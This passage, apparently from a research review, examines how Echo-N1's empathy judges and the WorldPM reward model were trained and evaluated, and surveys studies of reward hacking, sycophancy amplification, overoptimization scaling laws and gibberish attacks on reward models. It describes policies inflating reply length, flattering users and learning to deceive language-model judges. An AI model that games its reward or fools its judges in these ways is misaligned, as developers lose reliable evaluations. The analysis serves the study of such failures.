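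Whether this helps a judge of empathy depends on where the correct reasons come from. Wang and colleagues used reasons written by people, and they warn that even the strongest general models recover only about 40% of them. Their judge also improved less on creative writing, which was outside the training data, going from 24% to 25%. The Echo-N1 paper doesn't explain who or what decided which reasoning steps were "key". If those steps came from Gemini's analyses, the reasoning term rewarded the judge for agreeing with Gemini about the user.

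### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar replies

Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of pairs. The in-distribution set used conversations and preference labels from the same annotators as the training data. In the out-of-distribution set, a different model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies.

| Judge | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy judge, 32B | 93.30% | 69.00% |
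| Empathy judge, 8B | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 77.65% | 56.57% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 76.54% | 50.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.83% | 91.97% |
| WorldPM, scalar | 98.00% | 78.29% |

WorldPM is a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same preference data. Its figures are not directly comparable with those of the generative judges, which had to be right with the replies in both orders. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so the order makes no difference and guessing would get 50%. If we counted each order separately, the 32B judge's accuracy on unfamiliar replies would be between 69% and 84.5%, depending on how many pairs it got right in only one order, so it may be as good as WorldPM there. On familiar replies it would get at most 96.65%, so WorldPM is still ahead. However, WorldPM proved much easier to exploit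 when the researchers trained chat models against it.

Training raised the 8B judge's score by almost 7 points on familiar replies but by only 3 points on Kimi's. The 32B judge gained about 16 points on familiar replies and 12 on Kimi's, so more of what it learned carried over. Its score still dropped 24 points when a different model wrote the replies, while Gemini's did not drop.

Gemini's 91.97% is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that general models are unreliable judges of empathy even with strong prompting. The practical objection to Gemini is more convincing. It needed a prompt of thousands of tokens, designed with psychologists, and its performance fell sharply with a shorter one. Using it for the many thousands of judgments in a training run would have been slow and expensive. The 91.97% is also somewhat doubtful, because it is unclear from the paper who decided which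 of Kimi's replies were better. If Gemini helped decide, the score would partly measure its agreement with itself.

### Does the judge use what it infers?

None of these scores measures whether the judge has understood the particular user. In both test sets, the judge picks the better reply in a given conversation, which it could often do from a general sense of what a good reply looks like. WorldPM scores 98% without writing a user profile, which makes this explanation more likely, though it may pick up something about the user from the conversation.

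In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate personal fit from general quality. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, a model wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the answers that avoided the criteria more than 4 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria.

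The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. The judges had no information about the user, so this accuracy mostly reflects a general sense of quality. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past posts to the prompt, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn those posts into a list of likely criteria, and giving judges this list restored accuracy to its earlier level and often raised it further. This somewhat supports Echo-N1's method of writing a profile before comparing replies.

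Inferring the user's criteria seems to be the hard part. When Ma and colleagues gave the actual criteria to Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly old model, its preferences agreed with those of human raters on 97.5% of the pairs. But these users were asking about subjects such as entertainment and lifestyle. Someone in distress may reveal their needs less clearly, or want something they haven't put into words.

The Echo-N1 paper doesn't report how accurate its judge's profiles are. A simple test would be to keep two replies fixed and change the earlier conversation so that the user seems avoidant in one version and expressive in the other. If the judge adapts to the user, its verdict should change for at least some pairs of replies.

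If a profile is wrong, the user has no way to correct it. The student might have wanted a study plan, but if the judge has inferred that they want recognition, a reply offering a plan will tend to lose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *PERM* includes the support-seeker's perspective in the score as well as the supporter's, but a model still does the scoring. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) draws more directly on the user, with a model that infers up to five preferences from their message history and revises unsatisfactory replies based on what they wrote next. People who are poor at describing their needs in general may still notice when a reply misses the point. Their reactions are imperfect evidence, since a user may also welcome flattery, but they can at least contradict the profile.

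### A judge for replies that keep changing

During reinforcement learning, the judge has to score replies from Echo-N1's own chat model rather than from Gemini or Kimi, and the style of those replies can shift with every update. The 69.00% is therefore a better guide to the judge's reliability in training than the 93.30%, but it may still be too high, because Kimi wasn't changing its replies in response to the judge's scores.

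How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If it is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, a reply that is better than the reference earns the reward four times as often as one that is worse, so training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the judge overrates dramatic sympathy like "torture", the chat model will learn to write more of it, and the judge will be wrong about a growing share of the replies it scores. The paper doesn't break down the judge's errors on Kimi's replies, so we can't tell whether they were random or consistent.

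## Training against the judges: what Echo-N1's comparisons show

Zhang and colleagues tested two judges of empathy by training chat models against them. One was their own generative judge, and the other was WorldPM, the scalar reward model they had fine-tuned on the same preferences. WorldPM was more accurate on familiar replies (98.00% against 93.30%), but the chat model trained against it learned to exploit it almost immediately.

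WorldPM was a strong model to compare against. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe training it on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They also fine-tuned the model for use as a reward in GRPO and report gains of 4% to 8% on Alibaba's internal evaluations, so it can work in reinforcement learning.

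### How the replies grew

When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy against WorldPM, using either GRPO or DAPO, its replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps. WorldPM gave higher scores to longer replies regardless of their content, so the policy increased its reward by writing more.

The researchers traced the problem to their preference data. They had kept only high-scoring replies as the preferred ones, and these were typically longer than the rejected replies. They checked by hand and found that the longer replies often were better, so length was a useful clue in the data. It stopped being one once the policy could add sentences without adding anything of value. A test set drawn from the same source cannot expose this, because a judge that relied heavily on length would do well on it. This may account for part of WorldPM's 98%.

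Wang and colleagues found that as they scaled WorldPM up, it became more neutral about style, including length, and better at spotting answers that were well written but irrelevant or incomplete. NatureSelect's fine-tuning data therefore probably put back a bias that the original training had reduced. If so, the experiment is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that scalar models like WorldPM are unstable, generalise poorly and are easy to exploit, because it covered only one scalar model, fine-tuned on one dataset in which length and quality were correlated.

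During the run, the policy's entropy began to rise, meaning that it was trying more varied wording, and the reward and average response length rose with it. By the time entropy had peaked and started to fall, the reward was close to its maximum. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the policy exploring, then converging on longer responses because they received higher rewards.

With the generative judge, entropy also rose and then fell, but the reward grew roughly in a straight line, with no sudden jump. The researchers conclude that the policy was really improving.

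Excessive length is an easy exploit to notice because anyone can plot length, but developers still have to correct it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds written penalties during training as new exploits appear. Three of its penalties for creative writing target excessive length in stories that run past 2,000 words by adding epilogues or repeating the same confrontation.

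### Comparing with a reference answer

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to how they turned WorldPM's scores into rewards. The first was to compare each reply with a reference answer. In one run, the reward was WorldPM's score for the policy's reply. In another, it was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the reply was better than a fixed reference, taken from the preferred replies in their dataset. The reward and the reply length rose sharply after about 3,000 samples without the reference, and after about 4,000 with it.

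The researchers' explanation is that a policy that has to beat a solid answer must write something better and can't rely on a superficial feature such as length. This isn't fully convincing for a scalar model, which scores each reply separately. If they used the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward depended on the gap between the reply's score and the reference's. The reference's score is the same for every reply to a given message, so subtracting it doesn't change which reply gets the highest reward. If WorldPM overrates long replies, that can still be the longest one.

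The formula does change the spacing between rewards. Suppose four replies score 0, 1, 2 and 6 points above the reference, and the last one scores highest because of its length. If the raw scores are the rewards, GRPO turns them into advantages of −0.99, −0.55, −0.11 and 1.65. The formula turns the same scores into probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.998, which give advantages of −1.49, −0.25, 0.56 and 1.18. The long reply still has the largest advantage, but it is smaller than with raw scores. This is consistent with a delay. The delay may have been short because GRPO magnifies whatever differences remain, even when every probability is close to 1.

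A generative judge that reads both replies could make more use of the reference. For instance, it could detect that the policy's reply offers the same comfort in three times as many words. WorldPM cannot do this, so its runs probably understate how much a reference can help.

The quality of the reference also matters. For Echo-N1's own training on empathy, the references were replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro that had scored 3 out of 5, which made them easier to beat than the preferred replies in the WorldPM test. To remove conversations where the reference was too easy to beat, Zhang and colleagues had the policy write several replies to each message, compared them with the reference, and dropped the message if the replies already scored high with little variation. But the references stayed fixed after that, so they became easier to beat as the policy improved.

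*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a creative writing model without a fixed reference. It picks one of the policy's own replies at random as a temporary reference and compares the rest of the group with it. A reply that beats the reference gets +1 and any other gets −1. The standard rises as the policy improves, but it would also fall if the policy got worse, since a model that had drifted into a bad habit would be compared only with its own bad replies.

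Position bias is also a problem for any comparison of two replies. *Writing-RL* (2025), which also rewards beating a high-quality reference, always puts the policy's text second, where the bias works against it. Zhang and colleagues don't say which order they used when their judge scored the policy's replies.

### Wins instead of probabilities

The second change replaced the probability with a win or a loss. A reply that WorldPM rated better than the reference got the full reward, and any other reply got nothing. This also delayed the hacking, though Zhang and colleagues give no sample count. They argue that people judge which of two answers is better and rarely think in exact probabilities, so a win-or-lose reward is closer to the judgments in the data.

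A simpler reason may be that GRPO magnifies tiny differences in reward. Suppose WorldPM gives four replies nearly identical probabilities of beating the reference: 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is only about 0.011, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the slightly higher probabilities go to slightly longer replies, these meaningless differences push the policy strongly towards length. With win-or-lose rewards, all four replies count as wins, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this group.

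This protection fails near the boundary. If the probabilities are 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, two replies lose and two win, and the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so a trivial difference again has full effect. DAPO concentrates training on mixed groups like this one, because it replaces any group in which every reply wins or every reply loses. With win-or-lose rewards, lengthening a reply that already wins doesn't raise its reward, but lengthening one that would otherwise lose still can. That would slow the hacking without stopping it, which is what the researchers saw.

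The size of the benefit is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues describe single runs, mention no repeats with different random seeds, and don't define when hacking begins. They also don't give the number of samples per policy update. If it was 64, as when they trained the judge, the extra 1,000 samples gained with the reference answer amount to about 16 updates. Another run might have shown a gap half or twice as large.

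*Echo-N1* does not report trying the more direct remedies, such as preference pairs matched for length or a penalty on long replies. DAPO as first described includes a penalty for overlong outputs, but it is unclear whether Echo-N1's policy training kept it. Adjusting for length can also cause problems. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, had the opposite bias. Short stories scored too well because its judge looked for faults, and a shorter story has fewer sentences that could contain any. A strong adjustment for length often destabilised training, so *POLARIS* uses a milder one.

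### Was it the reasoning that helped?

Zhang and colleagues say that the WorldPM and generative runs used identical training configurations. But the generative run also used the humanlikeness judge, and they mention no second judge for the WorldPM run. People's chat messages are usually short, so a judge trained on them would probably label a maximum-length reply as machine-written. The humanlikeness judge might therefore have prevented the length hack even if the empathy judge had the same weakness as WorldPM.

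The paper leaves unclear how directly the humanlikeness judge could have kept replies to distressed users short. The formula for the total reward adds the two judges' rewards together, which suggests that both scored every reply. But the section on training data describes a mixture of empathy conversations scored for empathy and everyday chat scored for humanlikeness. In that case, the humanlikeness judge never scored the replies to distressed users, and could have shortened them only indirectly, by training the same policy to write short replies in everyday chat.

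The generative run also had a reference answer and win-or-lose rewards, so the fairest comparison is with the WorldPM run that had both. The policy eventually hacked that run's reward too. This is some evidence for the generative judge, because it leaves fewer explanations for the difference. The remaining explanations include the generative judge's reasoning, the humanlikeness judge and the lower-graded references. Training WorldPM alongside the humanlikeness judge would have separated the first two.

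*Writing-Zero* is the closest parallel and has a similar problem. Jia and colleagues trained the same 32B base model against a scalar judge and against a generative judge that compares pairs of replies. They report that the model trained with the generative judge improved consistently and resisted reward hacking better. They also say scalar judges tend to reward replies that are long or that explain at length how well they meet the request. But the scalar run used GRPO, while the generative run used the paper's new method with temporary references, so the judge and the algorithm changed together. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for generative pairwise judges on similar grounds, adding that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with.

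Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment at Meta, described in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" to score replies from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to predict its scores. Some judges scored replies immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained chat models against each kind of judge and had the gold standard score the results, which gave them a separate measure of quality that Echo-N1's comparison lacks.

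After training, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't agreed with the gold standard about equally well on a fixed test set. But chat models trained against the judges that didn't reason received rising scores from those judges and falling scores from the gold standard. Giving these judges written criteria from the gold standard didn't fix this. A chat model trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored high on the gold standard, while one trained against a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason showed severe reward hacking. This supports Zhang and colleagues' belief that reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit, and the result also held when the judges compared pairs.

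But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring replies, they found that the chat model had learned to deceive language-model judges without doing what the user had asked. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which the researchers had not used in training. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, which GPT-4.1 judges, a small model won around 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

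This undercuts the main evidence for Echo-N1's generative judge, which is the steady growth of the reward. Reward can grow just as steadily when a policy is gradually getting better at exploiting the judge as when its responses are improving. Zhang and colleagues had seen this with the prompted humanlikeness judge, whose reward kept rising while the policy wrote nonsense. They say that a robust judge should keep rewards closely tied to human judgments of empathy, but they report no human ratings taken during the runs. The generative run may also have ended before a subtler exploit could spread. Zhang and colleagues don't state how long it lasted, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps.

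### How the final model scored

The main test of the finished Echo-N1 consisted of 30 simulated dialogues of 12 to 45 turns. One language model, which was not given the scoring criteria, played a distressed user. Another directed the scenario and could bring up memories, move the plot along or make the user more defensive. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the chat model's replies.

The scoring represents the user's distress as a distance from a point of balance, measured along three axes: seeing the problem differently, feeling emotionally understood and feeling able to act. Gemini checks each reply for evidence that it moved the user forwards or backwards on each axis, and fixed rules turn its findings into numbers. For a dialogue to succeed, the total useful movement, which the researchers call energy, must pass a threshold. In addition, either the replies must have pushed in the right direction on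 average or the user must have ended up close enough to the point of balance.

Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 of the 30 dialogues according to the paper's text, though the table of individual cases seems to list 17. Its base model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded in none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial role-playing model from ByteDance, succeeded in four. With so few dialogues, the 95% confidence interval around 14 successes runs from about 30% to 64%, but the difference between Echo-N1 and its base model is too large to be chance.

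The overall score combines a movement score, based on the distances described above, with ratings from a panel of four language models. The panel rated how natural the language was, how well the replies suited the user's state and whether the conversation had any depth.

| Model | Movement score | Panel score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.73 | 91 | 90.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.58 | 82 | 86.55 |
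| Kimi K2 | 86.20 | 78 | 82.92 |
| Echo-N1 | 72.57 | 75 | 73.54 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 30.24 | 62 | 42.95 |
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 14.77 | 52 | 29.66 |

The improvement over the base model is large on both measures. Still, three larger general models scored higher without any of this training.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that Echo-N1 belongs with the leading models on outcomes, a part of the movement score where it got 94.48. The outcome score averages three measures, and Echo-N1's high result depends on the one with no upper limit. On the other two, Echo-N1 scored about 70 and the leading models about 90. The uncapped measure adds up net progress over the whole dialogue, and Echo-N1 scored 145.61 on it against Gemini's 124.2. Longer dialogues give a model more turns to collect points, and Echo-N1's averaged about 32 turns against Gemini's 22. Capping this measure at 100 would lower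 Echo-N1's outcome score to about 79, while the three leading models would stay between 91 and 95.

More surprisingly, the researchers' plots of how simulated users changed show that Echo-N1 helped them see their problems differently but made little or negative progress on helping them feel emotionally understood. The researchers suggest that it may overlook or even suppress a user's immediate feelings while trying to clarify the issue. The empathy judge's instructions warn against this. The judge may not have rewarded what its prompt describes, or what the policy learned from single replies may not have carried over to long conversations. The measurement could also be at fault, since a later part of the same analysis praises Echo-N1's performance in difficult emotional cases.

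### What the other tests add

The 30 dialogues cannot show how much of the improvement came from the judges, because Echo-N1 had supervised fine-tuning on conversations before reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues didn't put the fine-tuned model through this test. They did include it in a simpler one, in which a model reads 15 rounds of human-written conversation and writes the next reply, and a language model picks the better of two models' replies. Fine-tuning alone had made the model worse, since it won only 35.2% of comparisons with the base model. Echo-N1 beat the fine-tuned model 65.9% of the time and the base model 79.9% of the time, so reinforcement learning probably helped.

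The win rates from this test do not fit together well, though. The base model beat Doubao 58.7% of the time, and Doubao beat the fine-tuned model 59.3% of the time, which makes the fine-tuned model the weakest of the three. Yet Echo-N1 won least often against the fine-tuned model, while beating Doubao 95.5% of the time. One possible reason is that Echo-N1 was developed from the fine-tuned model and writes like it, so the comparisons partly measured style.

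A private test of what the researchers call IQ uses similar conversations to check whether a model remembers earlier details, keeps track of time and doesn't confuse itself with the user. These abilities matter for a companion, because a sympathetic reply does little good if the model has forgotten what the user said ten minutes earlier. The base model scored 45.45, the fine-tuned model 29.09 and Echo-N1 34.55. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop after fine-tuning on a data mixture with too much role-play and only 4.45% high-quality companion conversations. Reinforcement learning recovered about a third of the loss. All the reported scores are consistent with a test of 55 questions, which would make the recovery three questions.

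On the humanlikeness part of CharacterEval, a public benchmark for role-playing models, fine-tuning raised the score from 2.85 to 3.08, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 3.12. That means 0.23 of the 0.27-point gain came before the humanlikeness judge influenced the policy.

Language models also judged the private tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the graded replies used to train the empathy judge and the references that the policy had to beat. It then scored the simulated dialogues and was one of the models on the judging panel. It also ranked first in both parts of the overall score, and it may well be the best of these models at empathy. But the empathy judge had trained Echo-N1 toward something close to Gemini's preferences, so part of Echo-N1's improvement may be a closer match to those preferences.

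Human raters could have settled this, but the results include no human scores for the finished model, even though the paper's conclusion lists "high-resolution human evaluation" among its contributions. The panel's prompt calls for the view of a harsh human observer, but it is written for a language model. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the comparison or published a reply to it.

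Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that training on one reply at a time is a limit. Each conversation history was fixed in advance, so the policy's replies never affected later turns. A question that opens up the conversation three turns later gets no more reward than one that doesn't, unless the judge can guess the difference. They propose simulated users as the next step, and *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) is one of several later projects to train on whole dialogues in this way. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the criteria should change during a dialogue, because the same user may want reassurance first, understanding later and practical advice only at the end.

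## Why an accurate reward model can still be exploited

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of reply pairs, but the policy keeps changing what it writes during training. As a result, WorldPM's high accuracy on familiar pairs didn't stop it from rewarding replies simply for being long. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a general pattern. Early in training, a high reward usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards replies that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

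A policy can also exploit a reward model without producing any new kind of reply, because accuracy counts every pair equally, while training gives far more weight to the highest-scoring replies.

### How training magnifies a difference in reward

Written out in full, the earlier formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β is:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

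Z is the average of e^(reward/β) over the starting model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 20% of a model's replies to a message flatter the user, and the judge scores each of these one point higher than any other reply. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4. The share of flattering replies becomes 0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8), or about 65%.

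| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% |

The judge's scores are the same in every row. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point lead means people choose the flattering reply 73% of the time and the other reply 27% of the time. At low values of β, the policy still flatters almost everyone.

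The same reasoning works for any feature of a reply, such as its length or the number of questions it asks. Let t stand for 1/β, the strength of optimisation. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating shows that, as t increases, each reply's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Averaging the feature over all replies then gives:

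rate of change of the feature's average = covariance of the feature with the reward

The covariance is positive if replies with more of the feature tend to score higher, whether the developers wanted to reward the feature or it merely accompanies something they wanted.

For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance is share × (1 − share) × gap in average reward. In the example, flattery grows at a rate of 0.16 when its share is 20% and 0.25 when its share is 50%, then slows down. A rare feature therefore spreads slowly at first, so it is easy to miss in an early check.

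### A judge that is right nine times in ten

The judge in that example always overrated flattery, but a judge that usually penalises it can do just as much damage. Suppose every plain reply scores 0, nine in ten flattering replies score −1, and the tenth, which is especially lavish, scores 2. If plain replies are always better, the judge correctly ranks 90% of the pairs that contain one plain and one flattering reply, and its average score for flattery is −0.7.

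Flattery falls from 20% of replies to 17% with β at 2, but rises to 58% with β at 0.5 and to 99% with β at 0.25. Nearly all of the replies at that last setting are lavish flattery, which made up only 2% of the starting model's output. A developer who tried a little training first would have concluded that the judge discourages flattery. Reading the highest-scoring replies would have been more informative than measuring accuracy on random pairs.

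Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove the general result behind this example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). The total change in a feature's average equals the feature's covariance with e^(reward/β) among the starting model's replies, divided by Z. Under weak optimisation, this is approximately proportional to the covariance with the reward itself, so average scores decide the direction of the change. Under strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can reverse that direction. The result assumes an ideal policy that has fully adapted to the reward. Real training has limited steps and samples, so it may never encounter a very rare reply.

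### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues applied this reasoning to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or asked whether the model was sure of its first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

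They then tested whether this gap predicted behaviour, using best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger values of N produced more sycophancy on prompts where the judge had favoured agreement and less on the other prompts. An average across all prompts could hide both effects.

These questions have correct answers, so the researchers could count the errors. The result applies to emotional support only by analogy. When a user says that everyone at work hates them, a good reply might acknowledge the feeling without agreeing with the claim. A judge that has learned to reward agreement may not distinguish that reply from one that also endorses the claim.

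Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person shares the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this. If they are right, it would be a problem for judging empathy, because the person who knows best what they needed from the conversation would also be the rater most prone to the bias.

The researchers propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every reply that agrees with a false claim, just large enough to return agreement to its original rate. In the first flattery example, the penalty would be one point. In the second, with β at 0.25, it would be about 1.4 points. Flattery would return to 20% of replies, but almost all of it would be lavish, because the penalty is the same for every flattering reply. The method also needs a program that detects agreement, and the researchers warn that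 a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors. They proved that the penalty works in theory but didn't train a model with it.

### Measuring where true quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its quality falls. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised chat models against the smaller reward models. The gold model's scores served as the measure of true quality throughout.

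The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller judge's score kept rising. The researchers fitted a curve for each method of optimisation, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − c × ln d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and c describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at half the distance at which the gain returns to zero. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be exact near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

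Larger judges had a smaller c for reinforcement learning, while a hardly changed. If a is 1, for example, reducing c from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best gold score from about 1.4 to 1.8. More data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times didn't help.

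The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, although it raised the smaller judge's score. In effect, it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also distinguish between two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If a judge's score is true quality plus noise of equal variance, about half of any gain in the score is real, so the noise wastes effort but never lowers quality. The second kind can lower quality, but only when the policy produces replies unlike those in the judge's training data. Their example is a judge that has learned to reward length, as WorldPM had.

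The experiments used GPT-3 models and general written instructions, so we can't infer from them how soon training against a judge of empathy would stop improving replies. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. The chat model at Meta learned to deceive language-model judges, which suggests that this warning now matters.

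Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation in these methods and may have made it worse.

### How much more data helps

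Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each trained judge, they found the best gold score that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 replies per prompt.

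This peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

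Their theory also sets a ceiling on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among replies, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling, and the policy risks exploiting the judge. Aouad and colleagues interpret p as a measure of how well comparisons generalise across prompts. For a judge that adapts to each user, p would presumably be low, because a comparison for an expressive user reveals little about an avoidant one. Such a judge would need more comparisons to support the same amount of training.

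The study involved no human preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing replies rather than training a policy. Their prompts came from a public chat site and covered code, mathematics and many other topics, so the findings again apply to empathy only by analogy.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

The covariance rule also applies to the reward itself, whose covariance with itself is its variance. The average reward therefore rises quickly when a judge spreads out the scores of the policy's replies, and slowly when it gives them all nearly the same score. Accuracy doesn't measure this spread, because it depends only on which reply scores higher.

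Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the minimum training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is proportional to variance^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer, however accurate the judge is.

To test this, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained other judges to imitate it, using different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from a public dataset. They also made an artificial judge by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order.

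| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on dataset replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each judge to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on general instructions. The squeezed judge raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes through the data, one imperfect judge worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from imperfect judges levelled off sooner and could reverse because of reward hacking.

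After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the dataset's replies correlated at −0.51. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because the researchers compared only seven reward functions, including one designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

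For a project like Echo-N1, the last two columns of the table matter most. Of the three imitators, the judge trained without the policy's replies did best on the dataset but worst on what the policy wrote, so a developer who chose by the dataset would have picked the wrong judge. Razin and colleagues also found that different starting models did best with different judges, so a ranking of judges on a public benchmark may not hold for a particular chat model.

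Their main experiments used an algorithm that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would probably undo much of the squeezing, though it could also magnify noise. Dividing by the standard deviation can't help when all the rewards in a group are identical. If 98% of replies passed a yes-or-no test of humanlikeness, that would happen in about 85% of groups of eight.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

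A reward model can also make large errors on text that no person would mistake for a reply. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for such text, using only the reward model's scores. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter scalar model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. GPT-5's reference answers averaged 17.48 on this model, while meaningless fragments from two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78. In the second version, all 800 outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

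The judge gave random text an average score of −3.42, so it doesn't overrate all unfamiliar text. It has specific weaknesses that optimisation can find but ordinary test pairs don't reveal. The training prompts came from real chatbot conversations, and the test prompts included creative writing and subjective questions, but none of the results concern empathy in particular.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce similar gibberish. The researchers deliberately let their search leave natural language and removed the KL penalty, which is a strong defence against gibberish. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens and the starting model gave each of them a probability of 1 in 1,000. With β at 0.25, a policy that had become almost certain to write this reply would lose about 345 points, far more than the 26 points by which the best gibberish beat GPT-5. The real penalty would be smaller, because repetitive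 text becomes easier to predict, but still large.

The same KL penalty hardly affects flattery, because it measures how unusual a reply is for the starting model, and polite chat models already write plenty of mild flattery. In the first example, raising flattery from 20% to 93% of replies makes each flattering reply 4.7 times as likely, which incurs a penalty of 0.38 points.

### Detecting hacked replies

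A developer could also look for exploitation inside the judge. An ordinary scalar judge can base its score on anything in the text, including length and formatting. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a judge called InfoRM that first compresses each reply into a noisy summary and then scores the summary. Training rewards the summary for predicting which reply people preferred and penalises it for keeping any other information about the text:

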